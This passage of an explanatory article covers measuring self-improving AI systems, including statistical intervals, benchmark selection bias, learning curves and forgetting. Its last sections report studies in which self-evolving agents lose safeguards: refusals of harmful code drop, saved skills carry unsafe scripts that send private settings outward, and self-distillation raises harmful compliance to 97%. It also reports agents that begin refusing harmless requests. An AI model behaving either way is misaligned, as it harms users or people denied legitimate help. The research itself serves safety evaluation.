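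Removing only web search from the full system lowers the score by 1.9 points, and removing only the tests it built itself lowers it by 2.1, which add up to 4.0. But starting from a system with neither, adding only search raises the score by 6.1 points and adding only the tests raises it by 6.3, which add up to 12.4. Adding both raises it by 8.2 points. Search and tests probably fix some of the same mistakes, so each adds less when the other is present.

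Steps can also depend on each other. If a proposer writes good tasks but the verifier marks them at random, the model may learn nothing, and a perfect verifier is no use without tasks to mark. Removing either step would then remove the whole gain, so someone could wrongly credit each step with all of it.

Researchers have to run every combination of the steps to measure such interactions. Two steps need four versions, but five steps need 32, which takes too much compute for most training loops. They can instead test the combinations of two or three steps that seem most likely to overlap, and describe each of the other effects as the drop in performance from removing one step alone.

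### How much chance can change a score

Even with the right control arm, a difference between two scores may be luck. If a version gets a share p of n questions right, its score has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For two versions tested on independent samples of questions, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

and an approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way.

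Qu and colleagues published RSI-Env's scores without intervals, but we can calculate rough ones from the question counts. In the run with no stated direction, the GPQA score rose from 65.2% to 73.2% on 198 questions. The standard error of the difference is √(0.652 × 0.348/198 + 0.732 × 0.268/198) = 0.046, so the 95% interval on the 8-point gain is about 9.1 points either way.

| Goal of the run | Test | Questions | Before | After | Change in points |
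|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stated direction | GPQA Diamond | 198 | 65.2% | 73.2% | 8.0 ± 9.1 |
| Knowledge | SimpleQA | 500 | 82.0% | 88.0% | 6.0 ± 4.4 |
| Agentic work | AIME 2026 | 30 | 53.3% | 70.0% | 16.7 ± 24 |

The SimpleQA gain is the smallest of the three but the best supported, because SimpleQA has the most questions. The AIME result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 41.

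The knowledge run improved in two steps, first with a harness change and then with training. By the same method, the gains from these steps are 3.0 ± 4.6 and 3.0 ± 4.2 points. The total gain is distinguishable from chance, but neither step's gain is by itself, so it's possible that only one of the changes helped.

### Comparing the same questions one by one

These intervals are wider than they need to be. They treat the two versions as if each had answered its own sample of questions, when in fact both answered the same ones. A paired comparison looks at each question separately and counts how many the new version fixed, b, and how many it broke, c. The standard error of the difference is then

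SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

On GPQA, the new version got 16 more questions right. If it corrected 20 wrong answers and got 4 earlier right answers wrong, the gain is 8 ± 4.7 points, which is clearly above zero. If those counts were 50 and 34, the net gain is the same, but the interval widens to ± 9.0 points and includes zero. McNemar's test gives the probability that a fair coin would split the changed questions at least this unevenly, which is about 0.0015 for 20 against 4 and about 0.10 for 50 against 34. Qu and colleagues report only totals, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

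Pairing usually helps because similar models tend to succeed on the same questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many tests, the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. By this rule of thumb, the interval for the GPQA gain would shrink to about ± 6.6 and exclude zero. That makes a real gain more likely than the first calculation suggested, but only the question-by-question results could confirm it.

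Pairing can detect even smaller differences when each model answers every question several times. HumanEval has 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of them, Wang calculates that an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem can detect only differences of 11 points or more. Either pairing or averaging several answers lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

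### Why three answers are not three questions

Repeated answers can also make a result look more certain than it is. The variance of a model's average score is roughly

(D + P/K) / n

where D reflects how much the questions differ in difficulty for the model, P is the variation among its answers to the same question, and K is the number of answers to each. More answers shrink only the second part.

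Suppose a model always solves the same 129 GPQA questions and always fails the other 69. Asking each question three times gives 594 answers but no more information than the first 198. If researchers treated all 594 as independent, the interval for the RSI-Env gain would shrink from ± 9.1 to ± 5.2, and an unclear result would look clear. The right method is to average the scores for each question, then calculate the interval from the 198 averages.

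Test questions can also be related to each other. SEAL's 974 questions came from only 200 passages, and a model that misunderstood a passage would probably miss several of its questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies standard statistical methods to language-model testing, including a correction for related questions. For SEAL, the correction would treat each passage's questions as one group.

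### One good run or a good method

A precise score for one trained model doesn't show that the method would work again. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples and the starting values of an adapter. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes repeating the same training recipe on the same data, changing only the random seed that controls these choices. The benchmark's 1,000 questions gave a margin of error of about 3.4 points, but the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. The researchers concluded that some of the differences they had been reporting were too small to measure.

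Other projects found much less variation. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports three nearly identical runs of reinforcement learning, with average scores between 20.2% and 21.8% on the main tests. Most of the variation on individual benchmarks came from the scoring. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a standard deviation of only 0.3 points across three training runs. Scoring the same finished model again on 30 AIME problems gave a larger standard deviation, 0.7 to 1.2 points, even though each score averaged 32 answers per problem. Researchers need to measure training noise for each method, because a figure from another project could be far too high or too low.

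Results can vary even more when an agent runs the loop, because the agent may choose a different plan each time. The intervals for RSI-Env's single runs apply only to the systems those runs produced, not to what a typical run would achieve.

To judge the method, researchers should treat each complete run as one observation. Suppose three runs gain 6, 1 and −1 points. The average gain is 2 points, with a standard error of 2.1. With three runs, a 95% confidence interval extends 4.3 standard errors on either side of the average instead of 1.96, so the interval is 2 ± 9 points. Testing each final model on thousands more questions would hardly narrow this interval if the runs really differ that much.

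### The best of many versions

Keeping the best of several versions, as in Zhang and Li's self-editing experiment, favours lucky scores, and the bias grows with the number of versions. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 5 equally good versions will score about 2.3 points too high on average, and the best of 50 about 4.5 points.

ParetoRSI-Gym shows how much the choice of version can matter. Its agents collected data over five rounds to improve models in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and programming. After each round, the agents saw the model's scores on one set of benchmarks. The researchers kept a separate set of final tests hidden from the agents. The table gives average gains on the final tests, calculated from the published scores for three small models.

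| Agent | Last round | Best round by the scores the agent saw | Best round for each subject by the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | +1.0 | +2.3 | +4.1 |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.3 | +0.6 | +3.3 |

The middle column is a fair result, because the final tests played no part in choosing the round. Choosing a round was also sensible, since the visible scores peaked before the last round in seven of nine combinations of agent and model. The last column uses the final tests to pick the best rounds. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody could use a model with these scores, because they come from different rounds. Some of the extra gain may be real, if one round suited medicine and another suited programming, but the rest is luck.

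The method of calculation can also determine whether a result appears as a gain or a loss. A third agent, CheetahClaw with a DeepSeek model, lowered the average score by 0.3 points, but the average percentage change was a gain of 2.9%. This is because the same change in points is a larger percentage for subjects with low starting scores. Either figure is defensible if researchers choose it before seeing the results.

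### Forty-eight chances of a false alarm

In its main results, RSI-Env compares 12 final systems with the starting system on four tests, for a total of 48 comparisons. If none of the runs had an effect, a 5% threshold would still produce 48 × 0.05 = 2.4 false alarms on average. By the unpaired method, four of the 48 changes exceed their intervals, including two gains on SimpleQA and two losses on GPQA.

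Four gains are not many more than chance would produce, although pairing might reveal others. The two SimpleQA gains are more convincing than the count alone would make them, because both came from runs with the knowledge goal, where a gain on that test was the obvious prediction.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 48 comparisons, a result needs a p-value below about 0.001, so the 6-point gain on SimpleQA, with a p-value of about 0.008, would fail. If the researchers had named four comparisons in advance, by matching each goal in the self-improvement runs to its own tests, the threshold would be 0.0125 and the same gain would pass.

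All the comparisons on a given test also rely on the same measurement of the starting system, so if that system scored low on AIME by chance, all 12 final systems would seem to have improved. Scoring the starting system several times takes little extra work and reduces this risk.

The best remedy for selection is a final test that researchers use only once. They divide the questions into three sets: one for practice, one for choosing between versions, and one for the final result. Before using the last set, they fix the version, the prompt, the number of attempts and the measure they will report. If a disappointing result leads them to change the system, those questions have influenced the design, and researchers need new questions to support their next claim.

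The final test also needs enough questions. In an unpaired comparison, a rise from 82% to 85% exceeds the margin of error only with about 1,200 questions or more. Even then, a method with a true gain of 3 points would show a gain larger than the margin of error only about half the time.

### Tests that prior knowledge cannot pass

A model can do well on a clean final test by using what it learned in pretraining. New questions prevent it from recalling memorised answers, but they often need skills that it could have learned in pretraining. For example, the AIME 2026 problems were new but relied on existing mathematics.

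A stricter test uses facts newer than the model. The frozen base model should be tested on the same facts, because it may guess some of them correctly, such as when a new version of a library keeps most of the old function names. Web access should be off during the test, because otherwise a system that had learned nothing could look up the answers.

Invented rules make an even stricter test, because a model can't remember them or look them up elsewhere. In *SkillCenter*, Sha, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used such rules to test a library of 216,938 skills, most of them extracted from research papers and public code. They wrote 260 small tasks that depended on arbitrary conventions, such as a made-up checksum, and described each convention only in a skill file. For a second test, they took 18 real skills from the library and asked for exact details of the studies behind them, such as the dose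 of a chemical.

The researchers tested each model with no skills, with three irrelevant skills of similar length, and with three skills found by keyword search. In the two tests of missing knowledge, they also tested it with the one skill it needed. The irrelevant skills served as a placebo, to show whether extra text alone changed the result. The researchers also ran the first three conditions on ordinary programming and data tasks.

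| Model | Ordinary tasks, no skills | Ordinary tasks, placebo | Ordinary tasks, search | Invented rules, right skill | Study details, right skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 96% | 96% | 98% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 84% | 83% | 72% | 72% |
| GPT-5 mini | 93% | 91% | 91% | 100% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 93% | 92% | 99% | 61% |

On the invented rules and the study details, every model scored 0% unless it was given the right skill. The gains therefore can't come from drawing out something the models already knew, and the placebo rules out an effect of longer prompts.

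The placebo also helps to explain the losses on ordinary tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 77 fewer of 1,979 tasks with skills from the search than without skills. With irrelevant skills it solved 57 fewer, so most of the harm seems to have come from the extra text.

Instead of removing a step, researchers can supply the right skill directly to help find which step is failing. In one study, the library contained all 18 skills the questions needed, and the models could use them, but the search compared only titles and returned unrelated files. Better search would therefore help more here than a larger library.

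Sha and colleagues also pool the four models' results on the 18 tasks into 72 pairs and report a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. Pooling treats the four models' answers to the same question as independent, so this p-value exaggerates the certainty. The separate p-values, between 0.0001 and 0.001, are already strong enough evidence.

SkillCenter's tests measure whether a model can use knowledge it is given. A test of self-teaching would require the system to discover the rule itself. In the booking example, the researchers could freeze the base model, then change the library to require a randomly chosen gap of 1 to 60 minutes between meetings. The system could experiment with the library for a while. A fresh session would then have to write correct bookings without running the library, using only the saved notes or weights. A random guess would be right one time in 60, and each run of the loop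 could use a new gap.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether a system can find out the rules for itself. It consists of turn-based puzzle games with no instructions or stated goal. The player has to try actions, work out what they do, guess what counts as winning and plan how to win. About 500 members of the public tried the games before the launch, and people can solve all of them.

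When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder. In July, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 30.16%. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2. AI models can now learn the rules of these games and win them.

The scores depend heavily on the harness. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes, while the provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter but 70.3% with the standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%, so the choice of harness also changes which model comes first. If researchers tested a model with the standard harness before self-directed practice and with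 the adapter afterwards, they could measure a gain of about 30 points even if the practice did nothing.

ARC-AGI-3 records whether a player wins and counts the actions it takes. The action count shows how much experience the player needed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with the median person who completed each level. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than that person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. Random trial and error could not produce such a result. The model wrote compact notes on how the objects behaved and used them to plan.

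Games that were unfamiliar when a test was released may be familiar to later models, though. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares Opus 5's ARC-AGI-3 score with results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness, and it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning considers this consistent with training on the genre, but the evidence is indirect, and the newer models' near-perfect scores could still reflect a more general ability.

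ARC-AGI-3 also doesn't test whether learning lasts. A model's notes help it within one game but don't affect its test on the next. To measure self-teaching, researchers could let a system play one set of new games, save what it learned, and then play another set with and without the saved material.

### What a learning curve adds

A final score reflects both what a system learned and what it already knew. A learning curve separates them by showing the score after different amounts of practice. The table gives invented curves for three systems learning the changed booking library.

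| Practice tasks | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 70% | 74% | 77% | 79% | 80% |
| System B | 2% | 45% | 65% | 76% | 80% |
| System C | 2% | 4% | 9% | 30% | 80% |

All three systems finish at 80%. System A gained only 10 points, and its high starting score suggests it had somehow seen the new rule. Systems B and C gained 78 points each, but B passed 70% with at most 40 practice tasks, while C needed more than 40. If the next library comes with only 20 examples, B will be far more useful.

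The curve needs the same controls as a single score. At each point, researchers should freeze the system and test it without feedback, so it can't learn from the test. They should also plot a curve for the random-reward version. A sharp early rise in both curves would suggest the model was learning the answer format, while a rise only in the real-feedback curve would suggest it was learning the rule.

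A smooth curve can give false confidence, because every point usually comes from the same questions. If those questions happen to suit one method, it will stay ahead throughout training. Wang shows this with two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. One run was ahead at every step, but an unpaired analysis found no meaningful difference between them. A paired analysis put the lead at 1.7 standard errors, which is weak evidence. When Wang averaged each problem's results over five neighbouring checkpoints, the lead rose to 3.5, which is strong evidence.

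Researchers can also use learning curves to test recursive self-improvement directly. They could give the original system and its self-improved successor a new library with invented rules. Both should start near zero, since neither can know the rules. If, over several runs with equal computing power, the original needs 40 practice tasks to reach 70% and the successor needs 15, the successor learns faster. If the two curves match, the earlier changes may have raised the successor's scores on other tasks, but they haven't made it better at learning this kind of task.

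## How to detect abilities lost along the way

A learning curve tracks the task a system is practising, so it can't show what the system has lost elsewhere. In RSI-Env's knowledge run, the system got worse at science questions, which Qu and colleagues found only because they tested science as well. A system can also lose a safeguard, such as refusing to help with a crime.

### Why learning one thing can damage another

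A neural network uses the same weights for many tasks, so an update that helps with one can change its answers on another. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) trained a tiny language model on four tasks in turn, including addition and sorting digits. With ordinary training, the model's accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed as it learned each new one.

A nearly full network has even less room to learn new abilities without losing old ones. In another experiment, a model with 6 million weights that had already trained on 17,000 tokens per weight could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model that had trained on just 20 tokens per weight could learn Spanish and keep its English, as long as training penalised changes to its earlier predictions.

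Training can also narrow the range of a model's answers. If the model comes to rely on one approach, it may stop using another that some problems need, as happened with problem B in the pass@k example.

Skill files don't change the model's weights, but they take up space in the prompt, and in the SkillCenter tests even irrelevant files made Claude Haiku 4.5 fail some tasks it would otherwise have passed. Instructions can also conflict, for example when an agent applies the booking library's one-minute gap to an ordinary calendar.

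### The standard measure of forgetting

Let a(i, j) be the score on task j after round i of practice. The forgetting on task j after round T is the best earlier score minus the current one:

F(j) = max a(i, j) − a(T, j), where i runs over the rounds before T

The table gives invented scores for a model that learns three programming libraries in turn. The last column shows its scores on an ability it had from the start and never practised.

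| Tested after | Room booking | Invoices | Maps | Ordinary calendars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No practice | 20% | 25% | 15% | 90% |
| Round 1 (room booking) | 80% | 30% | 15% | 84% |
| Round 2 (invoices) | 72% | 75% | 20% | 86% |
| Round 3 (maps) | 76% | 66% | 70% | 81% |
| **Forgetting after round 3** | 4 points | 9 points | – | 9 points |

Room booking had lost 8 points after round 2 but recovered half of them in round 3. Researchers usually average the measure over the tasks from earlier rounds, which gives 6.5 points here. That average leaves out ordinary calendars, so a self-teaching system also needs tests of what the base model could already do.

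Comparing a system's current score with its best earlier score exaggerates forgetting when scores are noisy, because the best score is often a lucky one. Retesting the version that earned it gives a fairer comparison.

### PowerPlay's ban on forgetting

In *POWERPLAY* (2011), Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a rule that allows no forgetting. The program searches for a new task together with a change to its current problem solver. It accepts the pair only if the changed solver provably solves the new task and all the earlier ones, and the unchanged solver can't solve the new one. The search starts with pairs that need little computation, so the system begins with simple tasks.

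Checking for lost abilities takes much more computation as the collection of tasks grows. If the program tries 100 changes for each new task and retests every task so far after each one, reaching 1,000 tasks takes 100 × (1 + 2 + … + 1,000) checks, or about 50 million. The program could skip tasks that a change can't affect, but a change to a language model's shared weights might affect any of them.

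The guarantee is impossible for open-ended tasks, because nobody can list every letter a user might ask for or prove that the model will write the next one well. Language models also answer partly at random. If a model solves each of 1,000 tasks 99% of the time, it has only about a 0.004% chance of solving them all in one run, so PowerPlay's rule would almost always reject an exact copy of the current model.

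A program can lose abilities even if it never fails a benchmark task it used to pass. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that when a benchmark has a time limit, its score can rise with every update while the true score, the number of tasks the program can solve at any speed, falls. Suppose a program can solve six tasks, but all too slowly to count. Each update makes it fast enough at one task and unable to solve one of the others that are still too slow. After three updates, the benchmark score has risen from 0 to 3, while the true score has fallen from 6 to 3. The benchmark doesn't detect the loss because the program had never passed the three tasks it can no longer solve.

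### A regression test with a stated limit

In a practical test for lost abilities, researchers choose a fixed set of questions before practice begins and decide how large a loss they would accept on each ability and safeguard. They also save a complete copy of the system, including its weights, notes and harness. After practice, they give both versions the same questions. If any loss could exceed its limit, they go back to the saved copy.

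*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a similar routine for skill files. Developers would keep the library under version control, run a fixed benchmark from time to time, and review recent additions if the score drops in any category.

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) show that limiting losses in older abilities can reduce the gain on a new task. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Qwen model and chose the version that gained most on a new task while losing at most 2 points on average across nine older abilities. Under this limit, the model gained 34.6 points on chemistry questions but only 7.3 on bar exam questions. Another version gained 23.3 points on the bar exam questions but lost 9.9 points elsewhere.

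An average score can hide serious damage, so evaluators should compare the old and new versions' answers one by one. If the new version fixes 40 arithmetic answers but breaks 40 answers about drug doses, the total score stays the same. Safety tests should therefore have their own limits on how many answers can get worse.

Small losses can also add up. Twenty updates that each lose 1 point would all pass a 2-point limit, but the final system would be 20 points worse. Each new version should be compared with the original as well as with the one before it.

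### Why "no significant drop" is not enough

Suppose that between versions, 6% of all answers go from right to wrong and 4% go from wrong to right, for a true loss of 2 points. On 500 questions, a typical result is 30 broken answers and 20 fixed ones, and the paired interval for the loss is 2 ± 2.8 points. This interval includes zero, so researchers might report no significant drop. A test of this size would miss the loss about 70% of the time.

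To detect a loss d with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the loss is real, researchers need roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (c − d²) / d²

questions, where c is the share of answers that change. With c = 0.10 and d = 0.02, n is about 2,000. If only 5% of answers change, about 1,000 questions are enough. Detecting a 1-point loss with 10% of answers changing takes about 8,000.

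A tolerated-loss test reverses the burden of proof by passing the new version only if the whole interval for its loss lies below the limit. With a 2-point limit, a loss of 0.4 ± 2.8 points fails because the true loss could be as large as 3.2. A loss of 1.0 ± 0.9 passes, although it is statistically significant, because the true loss is probably below 2. If 10% of answers change and the new version has lost nothing, the test again needs about 2,000 questions to give it an 80% chance of passing.

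### RL's Razor

Some training methods cause less forgetting than others. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, and a robot model to pick up a can. They tried dozens of training settings, then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot model on opening and closing drawers. When both methods reached similar success on the new task, reinforcement learning left the older abilities nearly intact, while supervised fine-tuning often damaged them.

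The researchers explain the difference by how far training moves the model's outputs from where they started. They measure this with the KL divergence, calculated on the new task:

KL = Σ p₀(y) log [p₀(y) / p(y)]

where p₀(y) is the original model's probability of answer y and p(y) is the trained model's. To study it cheaply, they used a small network that had to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd by naming any digit of the right kind. Suppose the picture shows a 4, and training can end in either of two ways:

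| Answer | Before training | Ends close to the start | Ends far from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (even, correct) | 50% | 60% | 2% |
| 8 (even, correct) | 30% | 36% | 94% |
| 7 (odd, wrong) | 20% | 4% | 4% |
| **KL divergence** | – | 0.18 | 1.59 |

Both trained networks are right 96% of the time, but the behavior of one has changed far more. Reinforcement learning tends to leave a model close to where it started, because it raises the probability of correct answers the model already gives. Supervised fine-tuning moves the model towards whatever answers the examples contain.

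The small network had also learned to recognise clothing, and Shenfeld and colleagues measured how much of that it forgot. A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. For the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

A further test separated the effect of the training method from the effect of how far training moved the network. The researchers worked out which correct labels would move the small network least, then used them for supervised fine-tuning. This caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. How far the network moves therefore seems to matter more than the method, at least in this simple setting.

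### What later experiments changed

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also credits on-policy data, meaning answers the current model has just generated, with reducing forgetting. A model trained on answers from its original version still forgot a great deal, but generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data often prevented this. Training a model on its own answers therefore does not by itself prevent forgetting if those answers come from an outdated version.

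Reinforcement learning doesn't always prevent forgetting, either. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained a 4-billion-weight vision-language model on five recent tasks in turn, from medical images to financial charts. They compared its average score just after learning each task with its average on all five at the end:

| Method | Just after learning | At the end | Loss |
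|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22.5 points |
| Reinforcement learning with GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 points |
| GSPO, a newer variant | 70.1% | 55.9% | 14.1 points |
| Luo and colleagues' method | 69.7% | 67.3% | 2.4 points |

One method marks the weights that moved most during earlier tasks and penalises further changes to them. Marking random weights instead gave a final score of only 56.2%, so the choice of weights mattered.

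Luo and colleagues also question the use of KL divergence on the new task. A model's outputs can stay stable on that task while changing on old ones, especially when the tasks have little in common. They argue that researchers should measure the change on the old tasks, though this requires access to old questions.

Joshi and colleagues challenge the case against supervised fine-tuning. On a 97-question test of tool use, a version trained with smaller adjustments and smaller batches gained 1.03 points less than the highest-scoring version, a difference of one question, but kept 9.27 points more of its older abilities. In a separate experiment with a Llama model, supervised fine-tuning with well-chosen settings matched reinforcement learning on the new task with almost no forgetting.

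On-policy training still had an advantage on the bar exam. When forgetting was limited to 3 points, an on-policy method gained 18.5 points and supervised fine-tuning gained 7.3. The on-policy method also worked well across a wider range of settings. The experiments suggest that on-policy data makes forgetting easier to avoid, but the training settings can matter just as much.

Another approach is to train the model to preserve its earlier predictions. Marek and colleagues gave a small Llama model only the marker that starts a document, and it generated passages that resembled its pretraining data. They then trained it on a hardware programming language while penalising any change in its predictions on those passages. This almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. A similar penalty might help SEAL, which gradually forgot earlier passages.

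### Safeguards that weaken with experience

Scores on capability tests can stay steady while a system becomes less safe. Shao, Ren and colleagues tested safety before and after several kinds of self-improvement in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025). Models trained as Absolute Zero Reasoners became less safe, although they had practised only programming problems. When the researchers repeated the training for 200 steps and tested safety every 10 steps, they found that it declined gradually.

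Stored experience had a larger effect. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code at first, but only 54.4% after three rounds of collecting lessons from ordinary software tasks. Telling it to treat those lessons as references rather than rules raised refusals to 66.9%. In another experiment, a program rearranged an agent's working steps to solve more coding problems, and refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. In the final arrangement, the agent produced three answers and chose one, sometimes a more detailed and more harmful one.

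A safeguard can also fail suddenly. A simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily until about the 60th round, when its rate of unsafe answers jumped. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and stored a link between refunds and good ratings. Each check used only ten questions, so the timing is approximate, but the case shows why one test at the end of a long run may come too late.

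In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful browser tasks without stored experience and 51% after collecting experience from harmless tasks. They also tested whether a longer prompt caused the increase. Extra instructions of the same length raised the figure only to 38%, so the content of the experience was responsible.

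An agent can take more harmful actions even when its safeguards haven't weakened, because it may previously have tried such actions and failed. In household tests with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Zhao and colleagues attributed 39% of the newly unsafe cases mainly to stored experience that helped the model format its actions correctly. A regression test should therefore count refusals and failed attempts separately.

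Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, found that harmless skill files raised accuracy on ordinary tasks by an average of 10.3 points across five models and three benchmarks. The files also raised the rate of unsafe actions on harmful requests by 10.3 points. In a run-by-run comparison for Qwen3-30B, 50 of 151 safe runs became unsafe, while 11 of 165 unsafe runs became safe. In 24 of the 50, the agent took an unsafe action but never achieved the harmful goal, so a test that counted only completed harm would have missed them.

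Choosing skills by their usefulness raised unsafe actions by another 4.9 points over 100 steps of revision, while accuracy on ordinary tasks rose by another 9.6 points. A separate check on each action before the agent carried it out cut unsafe actions by 24 to 46 points and kept some of the gain in accuracy.

Saved skills can also carry unsafe behaviour from one session to another. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents a mix of malicious and ordinary tasks, then only ordinary tasks in a new session. In 15 of 21 combinations of agent and learning method, unsafe behaviour returned through the saved skills. For example, an agent might save a script that sends private settings to an outside address, then reuse it when someone asks for the standard setup.

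*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether learning caused a failure by pairing each learning agent with a twin that can't update itself. Its pipeline searches for tasks on which the learning agent fails and the twin stays safe. The results show that such failures exist, but not how common they are in ordinary use.

Zhao and colleagues found that adding refusals to an agent's memory reduced harmful actions but also made agents refuse more harmless requests. A safety suite should include both harmful and harmless requests, because starting to refuse harmless ones is also a regression.

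### Losses that no suite was built to see

A suite can only test abilities that someone thought to include. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) give an extreme example in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*. They added the word "Excellent" to each of 20 harmful requests that a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights handled safely. They then trained the model to answer the original requests as it would have answered the ones with the extra word, and used the updated model as the teacher for the next step.

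The word alone didn't make the original model less safe, but repeating the process did. The share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose from 31% to 97%. The researchers chose the point in training with the worst safety scores, so 97% shows how bad the problem can get, not a typical result. Scores on mathematics and instruction-following held up, so the model would have passed a suite with only those tests.

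Training records may not reveal lost abilities. Joshi and colleagues tracked how far the weights moved and how well the model fitted the new task. Neither measure distinguished the runs with severe forgetting from the others, but tests of older abilities did. Using only three tests, of general knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful requests, led to the same choice of model version as using all nine. But people had chosen the nine tests, so this result is little evidence about abilities they don't cover. Most of the damage appeared when the model had to write an answer, so multiple-choice tests could miss much of it.

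One way to look further is to compare the two versions' outputs on a broad sample of past requests, even without correct answers. Luo and colleagues prove that a model's average reward on an old task can change by at most

B × √(H × D / 2)

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum answer length in tokens, and D is the average KL divergence per token on that task. For answers of up to 200 tokens scored 0 or 1, a D of 0.0001 guarantees a loss of no more than 10 points. The guarantee is weak, but it needs no answer key. A large change in outputs isn't necessarily a loss, so people would still have to read some of the answers that changed most.

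A broad sample of test requests can still miss rare failures. If practice makes an agent mishandle one request in 1,000, a test of 500 requests has about a 61% chance of containing none of them. If users report such a failure months later, researchers can write a new test for it and run it on both the new version and the saved copy of the old one. If the old version passes and the new one fails, the fault came from the updates in between, and researchers can test the copies saved along the way to find which update introduced it.
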